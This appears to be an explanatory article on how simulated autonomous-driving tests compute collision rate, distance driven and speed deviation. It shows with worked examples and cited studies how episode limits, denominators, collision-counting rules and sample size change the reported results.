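# Collision rate, distance driven and speed deviation as safety metrics for simulated autonomous driving

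## What is a simulated driving test, and what do the three numbers measure?

A simulated driving test puts driving software in control of a virtual car and records how the car performs in virtual traffic. The software, called a driving policy, turns observations into steering, throttle and braking. The car it controls is called the ego vehicle. Each drive, called an episode, runs from a starting point until the car reaches a goal, runs out of time or fails, for example by crashing. Researchers often reduce the results of a batch of episodes to three numbers: how often the ego vehicle collided, how far it drove, and how much its speed differed from a desired speed.

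Researchers use simulation mostly because the alternatives are slow, expensive or dangerous. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* that on-road tests cost a lot, don't let testers control the conditions and expose other road users to immature software, while test tracks cannot reproduce the unexpected events of public roads. A simulator can repeat the same difficult merge a thousand times. Much academic work uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of towns and highways that runs on a video-game engine and generates the weather, pedestrians and camera images.

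Collision and distance figures normally come from a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions change what it encounters next. In an open-loop test, the policy only proposes a path for a recorded scene, and the tester compares it with the path the recorded driver took. A policy that drifts gently towards the kerb hits it in a closed-loop test, where the drift accumulates, but can look nearly fine in an open-loop test because each new frame puts the car back where the human driver had it.

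### One episode, from start to termination

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated drive in Town 2, a compact CARLA map of single-lane roads and signalised junctions, with 20 cars, 20 motorcycles, 20 bicycles and 20 pedestrians. The software picks two of 101 locations at random, places the ego vehicle (the car being tested) at one and computes the shortest route to the other. At each time step, the driving policy receives a bird's-eye image of the surroundings, the car's speed and current controls, and the next 15 points of the route, spaced two metres apart. It returns two numbers between −1 and 1. One controls the steering, and the other accelerates the car if positive and brakes if negative. The simulator then advances one step, and the cycle repeats.

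An episode ends when the car has driven 3,000 metres. If the car reaches its destination before then, it gets a new destination and keeps driving. The car fails, and the episode ends early, if it hits something, strays more than three metres from the centre of its lane, or spends more than 90 seconds below 1 km/h.

Other tests end episodes differently. *Driving on Memory* (2026) does part of its evaluation in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets, where an episode also stops when the car completes its route or reaches a step limit. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs every episode for a fixed 18 seconds, even if there is a collision. In the benchmark's physical version, which uses 1:18-scale cars, someone puts a crashed car back near its last valid position. The ending rule affects the later arithmetic because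 an episode that stops at the first crash can contain at most one.

Huang and colleagues trained their driving policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. A driving reward typically goes down for a crash and up for keeping to a target speed. A tester can use the same test to grade a hand-written policy or one that imitates human drivers.

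### What moves the other cars

Somebody also has to decide how the rest of the traffic behaves. There are four common answers.

In log replay, each of the other cars repeats the movements its human driver made in the recording and does not react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle brakes where the original driver kept going, the car behind may drive into it.

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula that sets how hard a simulated car accelerates or brakes, given its desired speed, its gap to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds. It doesn't steer the car, so the simulator has to keep the car in its lane by other means. *Discrete Contrastive Learning for Diffusion Policies in Autonomous Driving* (2025) replaced log replay with IDM cars because they react to the car ahead. Chen and colleagues note, however, that the formula is deterministic and doesn't capture the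 variety of human driving.

Learned agents are neural networks whose behaviour comes from training data, usually recordings of real traffic. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) grades such agents partly by how many are at fault in a collision with a test vehicle that departs from its recorded path.

In self-play, copies of one policy control all the vehicles during training, testing or both. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a merging policy in 500 scenarios and varied the surrounding cars, which ran the same kind of policy, followed IDM, or held a constant speed regardless of other traffic.

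Since most collisions involve two parties, a collision rate always describes a policy together with its traffic.

### Collision rate

Suppose a tester runs *N* episodes, and episode *i* contains *c<sub>i</sub>* collisions over *d<sub>i</sub>* kilometres and *t<sub>i</sub>* hours. The usual collision rates are

$$\text{per episode}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[c_i\ge 1],\qquad \text{per kilometre}=\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i d_i},\qquad \text{per hour}=\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i t_i}.$$

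The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when episode *i* has at least one collision and 0 when it has none, so the per-episode rate is the share of episodes with a collision. Some testers average *c<sub>i</sub>* instead. The two values are equal when every episode ends at its first collision.

If a policy drives 100 episodes averaging 500 metres each at 20 km/h, it covers 50 kilometres in two and a half hours. If it crashes once in each of ten episodes, its collision rate is 10% per episode, 0.2 per kilometre or 4 per hour. The hourly rate is the rate per kilometre multiplied by the average speed, so two policies with the same rate per kilometre will have different hourly rates if one drives faster.

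Published studies measure collision rate in several ways. Huang and colleagues report the share of episodes with a collision, the number of collisions per kilometre and the number per 1,000 time steps. Beerwerth and colleagues count collisions per 100 metres, which suits their miniature cars. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) gives the mean number of collisions per route. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies a whole network of junctions, defines the rate as the share of all vehicles that collided at least once.

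The definition of a collision also varies, which can change a result considerably. CARLA's *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics*, the manual page for an older scoring module, sets an impact threshold and does not count contact below it. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports the share of episodes in which the ego vehicle collides with another vehicle, and separately the rate of at-fault collisions, which are those that a stated rule attributes to the ego vehicle.

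### Distance, route completion and progress

The distance driven in one episode is the sum, over all time steps, of the car's speed multiplied by the length of the step. Testers average it over episodes. Where there is a set route, they can also divide the part of the route that the car covered, *ℓ<sub>i</sub>*, by the route's full length, *L<sub>i</sub>*:

$$\text{mean distance}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i,\qquad \text{route completion}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\ell_i}{L_i}.$$

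A car can drive a long distance without completing a route, for example by circling a block. Distance also depends on safety when a crash ends the episode, so a low figure may mean slow driving or an early collision.

A third version asks how far the ego vehicle got along a recorded human's path, compared with how far the human got in the same time:

$$\text{relative progress}=\frac{s_{\text{ego}}}{s_{\text{human}}}.$$

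If the human covered 100 metres and the policy 80, the ratio is 0.8. *iPad* (2025) similarly compares the policy with an expert's trajectory and takes the reciprocal of any ratio above 1. A policy that covers 125 metres when the expert covers 100 therefore scores 0.8, the same as one that covers 80.

Papers define route completion differently. In *Sim2Real-AD* it is the fraction of the planned route that the car covers before the episode ends, as in the formula above. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *DriveMind*, define it as the fraction of episodes in which the car reaches its goal, so a car that stops ten metres short contributes nothing. Huang and colleagues define it as the number of routes the car finishes within one episode, which can exceed 1. Wasif and colleagues report a route completion of 0.98 in CARLA's Town 2, and Huang and colleagues report 3.97 for their policy, from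 training in the same town. These figures are not comparable, because the first is a proportion of episodes and the second is a count of routes.

The two teams also measure safety differently. Wasif and colleagues report the average speed at impact and the percentage of episodes that reach the goal without a collision, but they don't include collision rate in their main metrics.

### Speed deviation

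Speed deviation is the achieved speed minus the desired speed, *e<sub>k</sub>* = *v<sub>k</sub>* − *v\*<sub>k</sub>*, at each time step *k*. Over *K* steps a tester can average it in three ways:

$$\text{signed}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k,\qquad \text{absolute}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|e_k|,\qquad \text{root-mean-square}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k^2}.$$

The signed average shows whether a policy runs slow or fast overall, but errors in opposite directions cancel. The absolute average counts every error at its size, and squaring gives extra weight to the large ones. Two invented drives, each with a desired speed of 10 m/s, make the difference visible:

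| Speed in four equal stretches of time (m/s) | Signed | Absolute | Root-mean-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 8, 12, 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10, 10, 10, 2 | −2 | 2 | 4 |

How the desired speed is chosen reflects a view of what good driving is. Often the tester fixes a value or a range. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) averages the ego vehicle's speed over 100 highway episodes and rescales it so that 20 m/s or less scores 0 and 30 m/s or more scores 1. This rewards speed more than it measures deviation, since there is no penalty for exceeding 30 m/s.

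Speed deviation can also be measured against the speed limit. The closed-loop score in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) includes a term that divides the car's average excess over the limit across the whole scenario by a threshold speed, which sets how harsh the penalty is. The result is subtracted from 1, with a minimum score of 0. This term penalizes only speeding, so a parked car scores 1.

The reference speed can also come from a human driver. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019) replaced a driver in recorded traffic with a policy and computed the root-mean-square difference between their speeds. Another option is to use the speed of surrounding traffic, as Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 closed-loop CARLA test routes, does in its "efficiency" metric. According to *BLUE* (2026), the scoring code divides the ego vehicle's speed by the average speed of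 nearby vehicles at 20 checkpoints, one for every 5% of the route, and averages the resulting percentages. Higher scores are better, and a car that drives faster than nearby vehicles scores above 100.

Finally, the passenger may choose the target speed. *Bench2Drive-Speed* (Shao, 2026) introduced tests that give the policy a user's desired speed as an input, and a Speed-Adherence Score that measures how closely the policy follows it. For policies without that input, the score only measures how often their habitual speed happens to match the request (*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

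### Why researchers report them together

Collision rate is a proxy for safety, distance driven for progress, and speed deviation for efficiency, which here means not holding up other traffic. Each is easy to do well on alone. A car that stays parked avoids collisions, and a car that drives through a junction at the desired speed without yielding has no speed deviation before it crashes.

According to *SimLingo* (2025), most models under an earlier version of CARLA's public leaderboard drove very slowly, because the scoring had no penalty for low speed and slow driving makes it much easier to react to other road users. Bench2Drive's designers added an efficiency metric to take speed into account. *Driving on Memory* plots collision-free routes against distance travelled rather than time, to avoid rewarding slow driving.

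Reporting the numbers side by side also shows when one improves while another worsens. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* fitted an existing policy, TFv6, with a component that lets a user request a speed. Over 48 routes, its Speed-Adherence rose from 69.64 to 82.53, but its driving score, which multiplies route completion by penalties for collisions and other infractions, fell from 92.59 to 88.47. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much one values keeping to the requested speed relative to the driving score.

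No standard requires these three numbers. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) reviewed about 100 peer-reviewed papers on reinforcement learning in CARLA and found 95 different evaluation metrics, which they group into task completion and progress, safety and comfort, efficiency, and overall performance. Their table of the more common metrics lists 35 studies under collision rate, 12 each under route completion and average speed, and six under driving distance. It has no row for speed deviation. However, their table of training rewards lists 59 studies under "speed control", a term that rewards a policy for holding a desired speed or penalizes it for deviating from one. In this literature, then, desired speed appears far more often in training rewards than in reported test metrics.

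## How do counting rules change the result?

Two testers can run the same driving policy through the same traffic and report different results if they use different rules for when a drive ends, what counts as one collision and what to average over. The size of these effects is easiest to see with an imaginary car whose driving never changes.

### Episode length

Suppose the car is equally likely to crash on every stretch of road, with a crash hazard of *h* per kilometre. On a very short stretch of δ kilometres it crashes with probability *h*δ and gets through with probability 1 − *h*δ. To drive *L* kilometres it must get through *L*/δ such stretches in a row. As the stretches shrink, the probability of managing that approaches exp(−*hL*). If the tester ends each episode at a crash or after *L* kilometres, then

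$$P(\text{crash})=1-e^{-hL},\qquad \text{mean distance}=\int_0^L e^{-hx}\,dx=\frac{1-e^{-hL}}{h}.$$

The integral adds up, over every point *x* along the road, the chance that the car gets that far.

If a car crashes once every ten kilometres on average (*h* = 0.1), then with a limit of 1 km it crashes in 9.5% of episodes and drives 0.95 km on average. With a limit of 5 km, it crashes in 39% of episodes and drives 3.9 km on average. Its crash rate per kilometre is 0.1 both times, but comparing only the per-episode rates would make the car seem four times as dangerous with the longer limit.

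Published tests differ in length by much more than a factor of five. *SCORP* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of cooperating vehicles, uses 8-second scenes. *VectorWorld* (2026), which tests policies in generated traffic, runs for 40 seconds (400 steps of 0.1 seconds). Huang and colleagues' episodes can last for 3,000 metres. At 10 m/s, the imaginary car would crash in 0.8% of the *SCORP* scenes, 3.9% of the *VectorWorld* runs and 26% of Huang and colleagues' full-length episodes.

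The two formulas also show that mean distance equals the crash probability divided by *h*, so it partly repeats the collision rate. If the hazard doubles to 0.2, the car crashes in 63% of the 5 km episodes and its mean distance falls from 3.9 to 3.2 km, although it drives as fast as before. In a results table, the safer car would lead on both metrics even though the two cars differ only in their hazard. Average speed up to the end of the episode avoids this double counting.

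Real hazards aren't constant, so even the rate per kilometre depends on the episode length. Suppose the only danger on a route is a junction 800 metres from the start, where the car crashes one time in ten. It crashes in 10% of episodes whether the limit is 1 km or 5 km, but the rate per kilometre is 0.10 with the shorter limit and 0.02 with the longer one. Because episodes end at a crash, the car also drives the start of a route more often than the end. With *h* = 0.1, only 67% of episodes continue past the fourth kilometre, so a policy that crashes early is tested less on the later parts of the route.

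### Time limits

Many tests run each episode for a fixed time rather than a fixed distance. In 60 seconds, a car at 5 m/s covers 300 metres and a car at 15 m/s covers 900. If both have a collision hazard of 0.1 per kilometre, the slow car crashes in about 3.0% of episodes and the fast one in about 8.6%. Per episode, the slow car looks almost three times as safe only because it drives a shorter distance.

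The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how much of a published difference in collision rates slower driving could explain. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* reports that, on one of its simulated highways, a policy trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 21 of 100 episodes and a language model choosing each manoeuvre crashed in 6. Their speed scores correspond to averages of 26.4 and 20.5 m/s. If all episodes had the same time limit and ended at a crash, the reinforcement-learning policy had 3.8 times the language model's crash hazard per second and about 3 times its hazard per kilometre. The shorter distance therefore accounts for only a modest part of the gap. The rest could come from better driving or from lighter traffic, because the paper notes that faster cars pull ahead of a slow ego vehicle and leave fewer cars for it to hit.

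In a very short test, a planner can also score well on avoiding collisions without seeing the current traffic. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, simulates a policy's planned path for 4 seconds. *Driving on Memory* tested a planner on it, replacing the camera input with stored impressions of earlier drives at the same place. The planner scored 98.3 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, against 99.0 for the version with cameras. The paper attributes this partly to more conservative driving, as a slower car has fewer interactions within the 4 seconds. The clearest loss was in the progress score, which fell from 90.0 to 86.0.

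### What to divide by

Huang and colleagues report three collision rates from the same training runs, so comparing the rates shows how much the ranking depends on the denominator. Four of their twelve policies are enough to show this. DriveVLM-RL is their own, and the others are baselines they retrained in the same simulated town.

| Policy | Mean distance (m) | Share of episodes with a collision | Collisions per km | Collisions per 1,000 steps |
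|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-SR | 53 | 0.024 | 42.73 | 0.192 |
| TIRL-SAC | 14 | 0.083 | 130.77 | 3.028 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 1,347 | 0.190 | 1.61 | 0.357 |
| Revolve-auto | 1,284 | 0.930 | 0.81 | 0.281 |

Revolve-auto collides in 93% of episodes, the highest share of the twelve policies, but has the lowest collision rate per kilometre. TIRL-SAC looks fairly safe when collisions are counted per episode, but it has the highest rate per kilometre because it hardly moves.

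Episodes end at the first crash, so DriveVLM-RL's 0.19 collisions per episode, spread over 1.347 km, should come to about 0.14 per kilometre, but the reported figure is 1.61. The two columns therefore can't both be simple totals over the same episodes. The order of averaging may explain the difference. Suppose one drive ends in a crash after two metres and another covers a kilometre safely. Dividing total collisions by total distance gives about 1 per kilometre, while averaging the two drives' separate rates, 500 and 0, gives 250.

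Averaging drive by drive is common. *ReactSim-Bench* computes its rates within each scenario and then averages over scenarios, and Beerwerth and colleagues compute theirs run by run. This distorts the result less in Beerwerth's test, where all runs last 18 seconds and cover similar distances. But three miniature cars together cover only about 39 metres in one physical run, so a single collision counts as roughly 2.5 per 100 metres. The mean over the 27 physical runs is 4.49 collisions per 100 metres, while the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the runs, is 2.45.

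Collision speed depends on the denominator even more. Huang and colleagues' training figure averages over every control step, counting steps without a collision as zero, while their test figure averages only over collisions. An older policy of theirs, VLM-RL, has a collision speed of 0.008 km/h by the training rule and 10.09 km/h by the test rule. Huang and colleagues warn that the two figures are not comparable. Wasif and colleagues also average only over collisions, so their figure should be compared with the test figure.

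*VectorWorld* measures collisions as a share of episodes but off-road driving as a share of time steps. A car that leaves the road for one second in every 40-second episode therefore has an off-road rate of 2.5%. The rate would be 100% if it were counted by episode, as collisions are.

### When does one collision become two?

A simulator usually detects a collision by checking, at each time step, whether the outlines of two vehicles overlap. At ten steps per second, two cars that scrape along each other for two seconds overlap in 20 steps, and whoever defines the metric must decide how many collisions to count.

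*ReactSim-Bench* counts repeated overlap between the same two vehicles as one collision, recorded at the first step of overlap. Beerwerth and colleagues require three consecutive steps with overlap before a collision begins and five consecutive steps without overlap before it ends, so that errors in the measured positions don't produce false collisions. *FlashDrive* (2026) records only whether a collision occurred during the drive.

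Suppose the ego vehicle touches car A for 20 steps, separates from it for 8 steps, touches it again for 10, and later brushes car B for 2. Applied to this one drive, the rules give the following counts:

| Rule for repeated contact | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Every overlapping time step | 32 |
| Every new contact | 3 |
| Beerwerth and colleagues | 2 |
| *ReactSim-Bench* | 2 |
| *FlashDrive* | 1 |

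Beerwerth's rule and *ReactSim-Bench*'s rule both give two collisions here, but only by coincidence. Beerwerth's rule counts two collisions with car A and ignores the contact with car B because it is too short. *ReactSim-Bench*'s rule counts one collision with each car.

If the episode had ended at the first contact, the count would have been one. In Beerwerth's physical tests, the run continues after a crash, so a poor policy can crash more than once in the same run.

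### Which events end the drive, and which count?

Huang and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment in which hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist neither ended the episode nor counted towards the collision rate. VLM-RL's collision rate was 0.407 in the main experiment and 0.170 in this version, while its mean distance rose from 807 to 1,024 metres. The policy looks more than twice as safe by collision rate, even though a separate metric shows that it hit at least one of these vulnerable road users in about a third of recent episodes. The rule change isn't the only difference between the two experiments, because the team retrained the policy for this version without any collision penalty, but it seems unlikely that removing the penalty made the policy safer.

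Even papers that use the same simulator can count collisions differently. Three papers use AlpaSim, an open-source simulator led by Nvidia that places the ego vehicle in scenes reconstructed from recorded drives. *FlashDrive* counts any front, side or rear collision. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports only at-fault collisions, which include front and side impacts but not rear ones. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) also reports at-fault collisions, but stops evaluating at the first collision of any type, so if another car rear-ends the ego vehicle, any at-fault collision that would have followed is not counted.

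*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026), an entry to an AlpaSim competition, shows how excluding rear collisions changes the result. The team added an automatic emergency brake to their policy and ran it on the same 150 scenes. In the first set of runs, scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 35 to 12, or by 66%, while scenes in which another car hit the ego vehicle from behind rose from 15 to 25. Counting both kinds, and assuming that no scene had both, collisions fell from 50 to 37, or by 26%. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano call abrupt braking "a genuine safety hazard in real-world traffic".

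In the competition, a scene with an at-fault collision scores zero, while a car that is hit from behind stops gaining progress but keeps what it has. The score for progress is the share of the route covered divided by 0.8, with a maximum of 1. A car halfway along its route therefore scores 0.625 if another car hits it from behind and 0 if it causes a crash. Cars that cover 80% and 100% of the route both score 1. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* adds that AlpaSim measures progress along the recorded path, so a car that takes a different but valid route can lose points.

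The completion rate also depends on how reaching the goal is defined. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* counts a drive as complete if the vehicle gets within two metres of its goal, even if it crashed on the way. Suppose 95 of 100 vehicles arrive, but 10 of those collided first. The completion rate is 95%, but the paper's separate "score", which also requires no collision or off-road event, could be at most 85%.

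The way slow driving is scored can also change a result. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two protocols for scoring the Bench2Drive routes. The older protocol multiplies the driving score by 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly. The newer one moves slow driving into a separate efficiency metric and allows more time for the route. A car that finishes a route with two slow-driving infractions and no others scores 49 out of 100 under the older protocol and 100 under the newer one.

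The same published model, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.89 under the older protocol and 73.86 under the newer one. The order of models can change as well. In the results that Wang and colleagues collected, VAD scores higher than UniAD under the older protocol (39.42 to 37.72) but lower under the newer one (42.35 to 45.81). Those figures come from different papers, so some of the reversal may be noise between runs.

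### Averaging speed

Three cars have a desired speed of 15 m/s. One spends half its time at 10 m/s and half at 20, and the other two hold a steady speed.

| Car | Mean speed (m/s) | Signed deviation | Absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between 10 and 20 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Steady at 10 | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Steady at 20 | 20 | +5 | 5 |

The absolute deviation is 5 m/s for all three cars. The root-mean-square deviation is also 5 m/s, because each car is always exactly 5 m/s off. The signed average distinguishes the slow car from the fast one, but it is zero for the alternating car, as it would be for a car with no deviation. The signed and absolute figures together distinguish all three. Speed rewards used in training can have the same problem. *Enhanced Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Chu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses a speed reward based on the absolute difference, which gives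 the steady slow car and the steady fast car the same reward.

Speed deviation also depends on whether the tester samples speed at equal times or equal distances. The alternating car in that example spends half its time at each speed, but it covers twice as much road at 20 m/s as at 10 m/s. Sampling at equal distances therefore raises its mean speed to 16.7 m/s and its signed deviation to +1.7 m/s. Stops make the difference larger. If a car waits at a red light for a minute and then drives at the target speed of 15 m/s for a minute, its absolute deviation is 7.5 m/s averaged over time but zero averaged over distance, because the car covers no distance while it waits.

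Episodes of unequal length raise the same problem. Suppose a policy drives at 25 m/s for 10 seconds and crashes, then completes a second episode at 15 m/s for 90 seconds. With a desired speed of 15 m/s, the average signed deviation is +1 m/s if the tester weights the average by time, +1.6 m/s if by distance, and +5 m/s if each episode counts equally. If the tester keeps only the episodes without a crash, it is 0, because all the speeding occurred in the episode that crashed.

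*Are LLMs The Way Forward?* gives each episode equal weight and applies its 20-to-30 m/s scale only to the overall average. The order affects the score here too. Two episodes at 15 and 25 m/s average 20 m/s, which scores 0, but scoring each episode first would give 0 and 0.5, for an average of 0.25. Since everything below 20 m/s also scores 0, a car averaging 5 m/s gets the same score as one averaging 19 m/s.

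Short tests also give more weight to the start of the drive. A car that accelerates from rest at 3 m/s² takes five seconds to reach a target speed of 15 m/s. If it then holds that speed, its average absolute deviation from the target is 4.7 m/s over an 8-second episode and 0.6 m/s over a minute. Beerwerth and colleagues also found that measures such as average speed and lane-keeping were more sensitive to the length of the evaluation than the collision count was.

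All of these figures depend on the desired speed being sensible. With a fixed target of 15 m/s, a car in a queue moving at 5 m/s has a deviation of −10 m/s however well it drives, and can reduce it only by closing up on the car ahead or going round the queue. In heavy rain, a car that slows to 11 m/s because it needs longer to stop has a deviation of −4 m/s, while one that continues at 15 m/s has none. A tester can lower the target in bad weather, and can report speed deviation separately for the time when the road ahead was clear. Time headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's speed, is a simple way to check whether the road was clear. If it is several seconds, traffic isn't holding the car back.

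### What a paper has to state

Papers use the name "collision rate" for different calculations. In their survey, Delavari and colleagues describe it as the frequency of collisions "per episode or over the evaluation period". Chu and colleagues define it as collisions per kilometre, and define a second metric, "collision occurrences", as collisions divided by distance and multiplied by 100. They report both as percentages, 0.4% and 0.5% respectively for their own method. If both were calculated from the same drives and unit of distance, the second would be 100 times the first.

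*SCORP* (Bai et al.) reports a collision rate of 1.89% at an average speed of 8.61 m/s, in scenes with up to 32 vehicles, but it is unclear whether this is a percentage of vehicles or of scenes. A vehicle at that speed covers about 69 metres in 8 seconds. If 1.89% of vehicles collide, that is roughly 0.27 colliding vehicles per kilometre driven. If 1.89% of scenes contain a collision, the rate could be more than ten times lower.

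A paper can prevent much of this by printing its raw totals: episodes, collisions, kilometres and hours. Readers can then compute whichever rate they need, and judge how far chance could have moved it. The totals still need some description:

- **Ending:** the distance or time limit, every event that ends an episode early, and how many episodes ended each way.
- **Collisions:** which contacts count, how the tester handles repeated contact, and the rule for fault. Total collisions should appear beside at-fault ones.
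- **Unit:** whether a percentage is a share of episodes, vehicles or time steps.
- **Averaging:** whether the tester pooled all drives or averaged a figure for each, and whether crashed drives are included.
- **Distance:** whether it means road driven, progress along a route or progress along a recorded path, and any ceiling on the score.
- **Speed:** the desired speed and how it changes with limits, traffic and weather, the signed and absolute deviations, and any clipping, with the order of clipping and averaging.

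## How much simulated driving does a collision rate need?

Even when a paper states all its counting rules, its collision rate depends partly on chance. Suppose a policy has a 2% chance of crashing in each episode. In a test of 100 episodes, it has a 13% chance of not crashing at all and a 14% chance of crashing four times or more. A reader who sees only one such test therefore can't tell whether a low collision rate is due to a safe policy or to chance.

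### No crashes in *n* episodes

If each episode independently has a chance *p* of a crash, the chance of *n* episodes in a row without a crash is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After such a run, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. A policy with a higher crash rate would complete *n* episodes without a crash less than one time in twenty.

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

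By the rule of three, the true crash rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 episodes without a crash, 0.3% after 1,000, and 0.03% after 10,000.

The rule assumes that each episode is an independent sample of the driving the tester cares about. A tester learns less from ten runs on each of ten routes than from one run on each of 100 routes, because a policy that handles a junction well once will probably do so again. A second run adds no information if the simulator repeats the episode exactly.

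### Kilometres, and human drivers

If crashes occur at a constant rate of *h* per kilometre, the chance of driving *D* kilometres without one is exp(−*hD*). That chance falls to 5% when *h* is about 3/*D*, so 3/*D* is the 95% upper bound on the crash rate after *D* kilometres without a crash. A hundred crash-free episodes of one kilometre each are therefore consistent with a rate as high as 0.03 per kilometre, or about one crash every 33 kilometres.

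Human drivers do far better than that. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 vehicle-kilometres across the United States in 2021, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres from a study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. To show with 95% confidence that a policy crashes less often than the national rate, a tester would need about 2.5 million kilometres without a crash, compared with about 74,000 for the San Francisco rate.

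The definitions of a collision have to match, though. A simulator usually counts any contact, but drivers don't report many scrapes to the police, so a tester who uses the national figure should count only simulated collisions that would plausibly lead to a police report. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe only the national figure as police-reported, so the San Francisco figure may reflect minor crashes as well as busier streets.

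The national figure also counts crashes, whereas a simulated test counts how often one car is in a crash. If every crash involved two vehicles, the average vehicle would be in a crash every 415,000 kilometres, and 1.2 million kilometres of simulated driving without a crash would be enough.

### Two crashes against five

Suppose policy A crashes in 2 of 100 episodes and policy B in 5. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true crash rate is 0.2% to 7.0% for A and 1.6% to 11.3% for B. The intervals overlap heavily, but a more direct check is how often a difference this large would occur by chance. If the policies are equally safe, each of the seven crashes is about equally likely to come from either policy, like a coin toss. Seven tosses split 5–2 or more unevenly 45% of the time, so the result is hardly evidence that A is safer.

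If the true rates are 2% and 5%, a tester needs about 590 episodes per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Smaller differences need many more. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, the reinforcement-learning policy avoided a collision in 89 of 100 highway episodes, and one of the language models avoided a collision in 91. Detecting a difference between true crash rates of 11% and 9% would take about 3,500 episodes per policy. On the paper's other highway, the gap of 21 crashes to 6 is too large to attribute to chance in the test episodes.

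The paper's design allows a more precise comparison of policies. Episode *k* of every test starts from random seed *k*, so all the policies face the same 100 starting situations. A tester can then compare two policies using only the episodes in which one crashed and the other didn't, which removes the luck of drawing easier or harder traffic. This comparison requires results for each episode, which the totals don't provide.

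The precision of a crash rate depends mainly on the number of crashes observed. With *k* crashes, the 95% margin is roughly 2/√*k* of the rate, which is about 100% for four crashes and 20% for 100. A safer policy crashes less often, so it needs a longer test to reach the same precision. Measuring a rate of one crash per 829,000 kilometres to within 20% would take about 83 million kilometres.

### Tests of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 episodes

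The number of episodes in published tests varies widely. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* uses 100 per environment. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) tests policies on 1,000 recorded scenarios held out of training. With 1,000 scenarios, a measured collision rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving Using Cognitive Driver Behavioral Models and Reinforcement Learning*, ran 10,000 episodes of 200 seconds for each policy at each traffic density, from an empty road to 30 surrounding cars, or up to two years of simulated driving per policy. They could simulate this much driving because their simulator is very simple, with a three-lane highway, seven possible actions and one-second time steps. CARLA is much slower because it renders camera images.

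*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* also uses 10,000 test scenarios. The paper trains policies by self-play and, in some versions, adds a penalty for departing from a small sample of human driving. In log replay, the at-fault collision rate was 2.1 ± 0.5% for the policy trained without human data and 0.7 ± 0.3% for the one given 30 minutes of human driving, a difference well outside the margins. The rate was 0.6 ± 0.2% with three hours of human driving and 0.8 ± 0.3% with 30 hours. A test of this size can't separate those two rates from the 30-minute rate, so there is no sign in the collision rate that more than 30 minutes helped.

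Driving 10,000 of these nine-second scenarios takes only 25 hours and covers 900 kilometres at 10 m/s. A policy that completed all of them without a crash could still have a true rate of one crash every 300 kilometres.

### Variation between runs

The margins above account only for chance variation in the test episodes. Rerunning the same software, or retraining the same policy from a different random seed, also changes the results.

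CARLA's public leaderboard, which ranks policies by driving score out of 100, gives an example of the first kind. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) found in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* that identical submissions to the leaderboard's second version differed by more than one point. The best score in their comparison was 6.9, and their own two entries scored 5.2 and 5.6. They trained the 5.6 entry on a filtered dataset and describe its performance as slightly better, but the 0.4-point gap is less than half the difference they saw between identical submissions. These scores therefore can't show whether filtering improved the driving. They recommend using multiple seeds before drawing strong conclusions.

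Long routes probably contribute to this noise. The public routes for that version average about 9 to 12 kilometres and contain around 100 hazardous situations each. Every collision with a vehicle multiplies the route's score by 0.6. When Zimmerlin and colleagues split the routes into 400 short ones with one situation each, their models scored about 85, with a standard deviation of at most one point across three training seeds.

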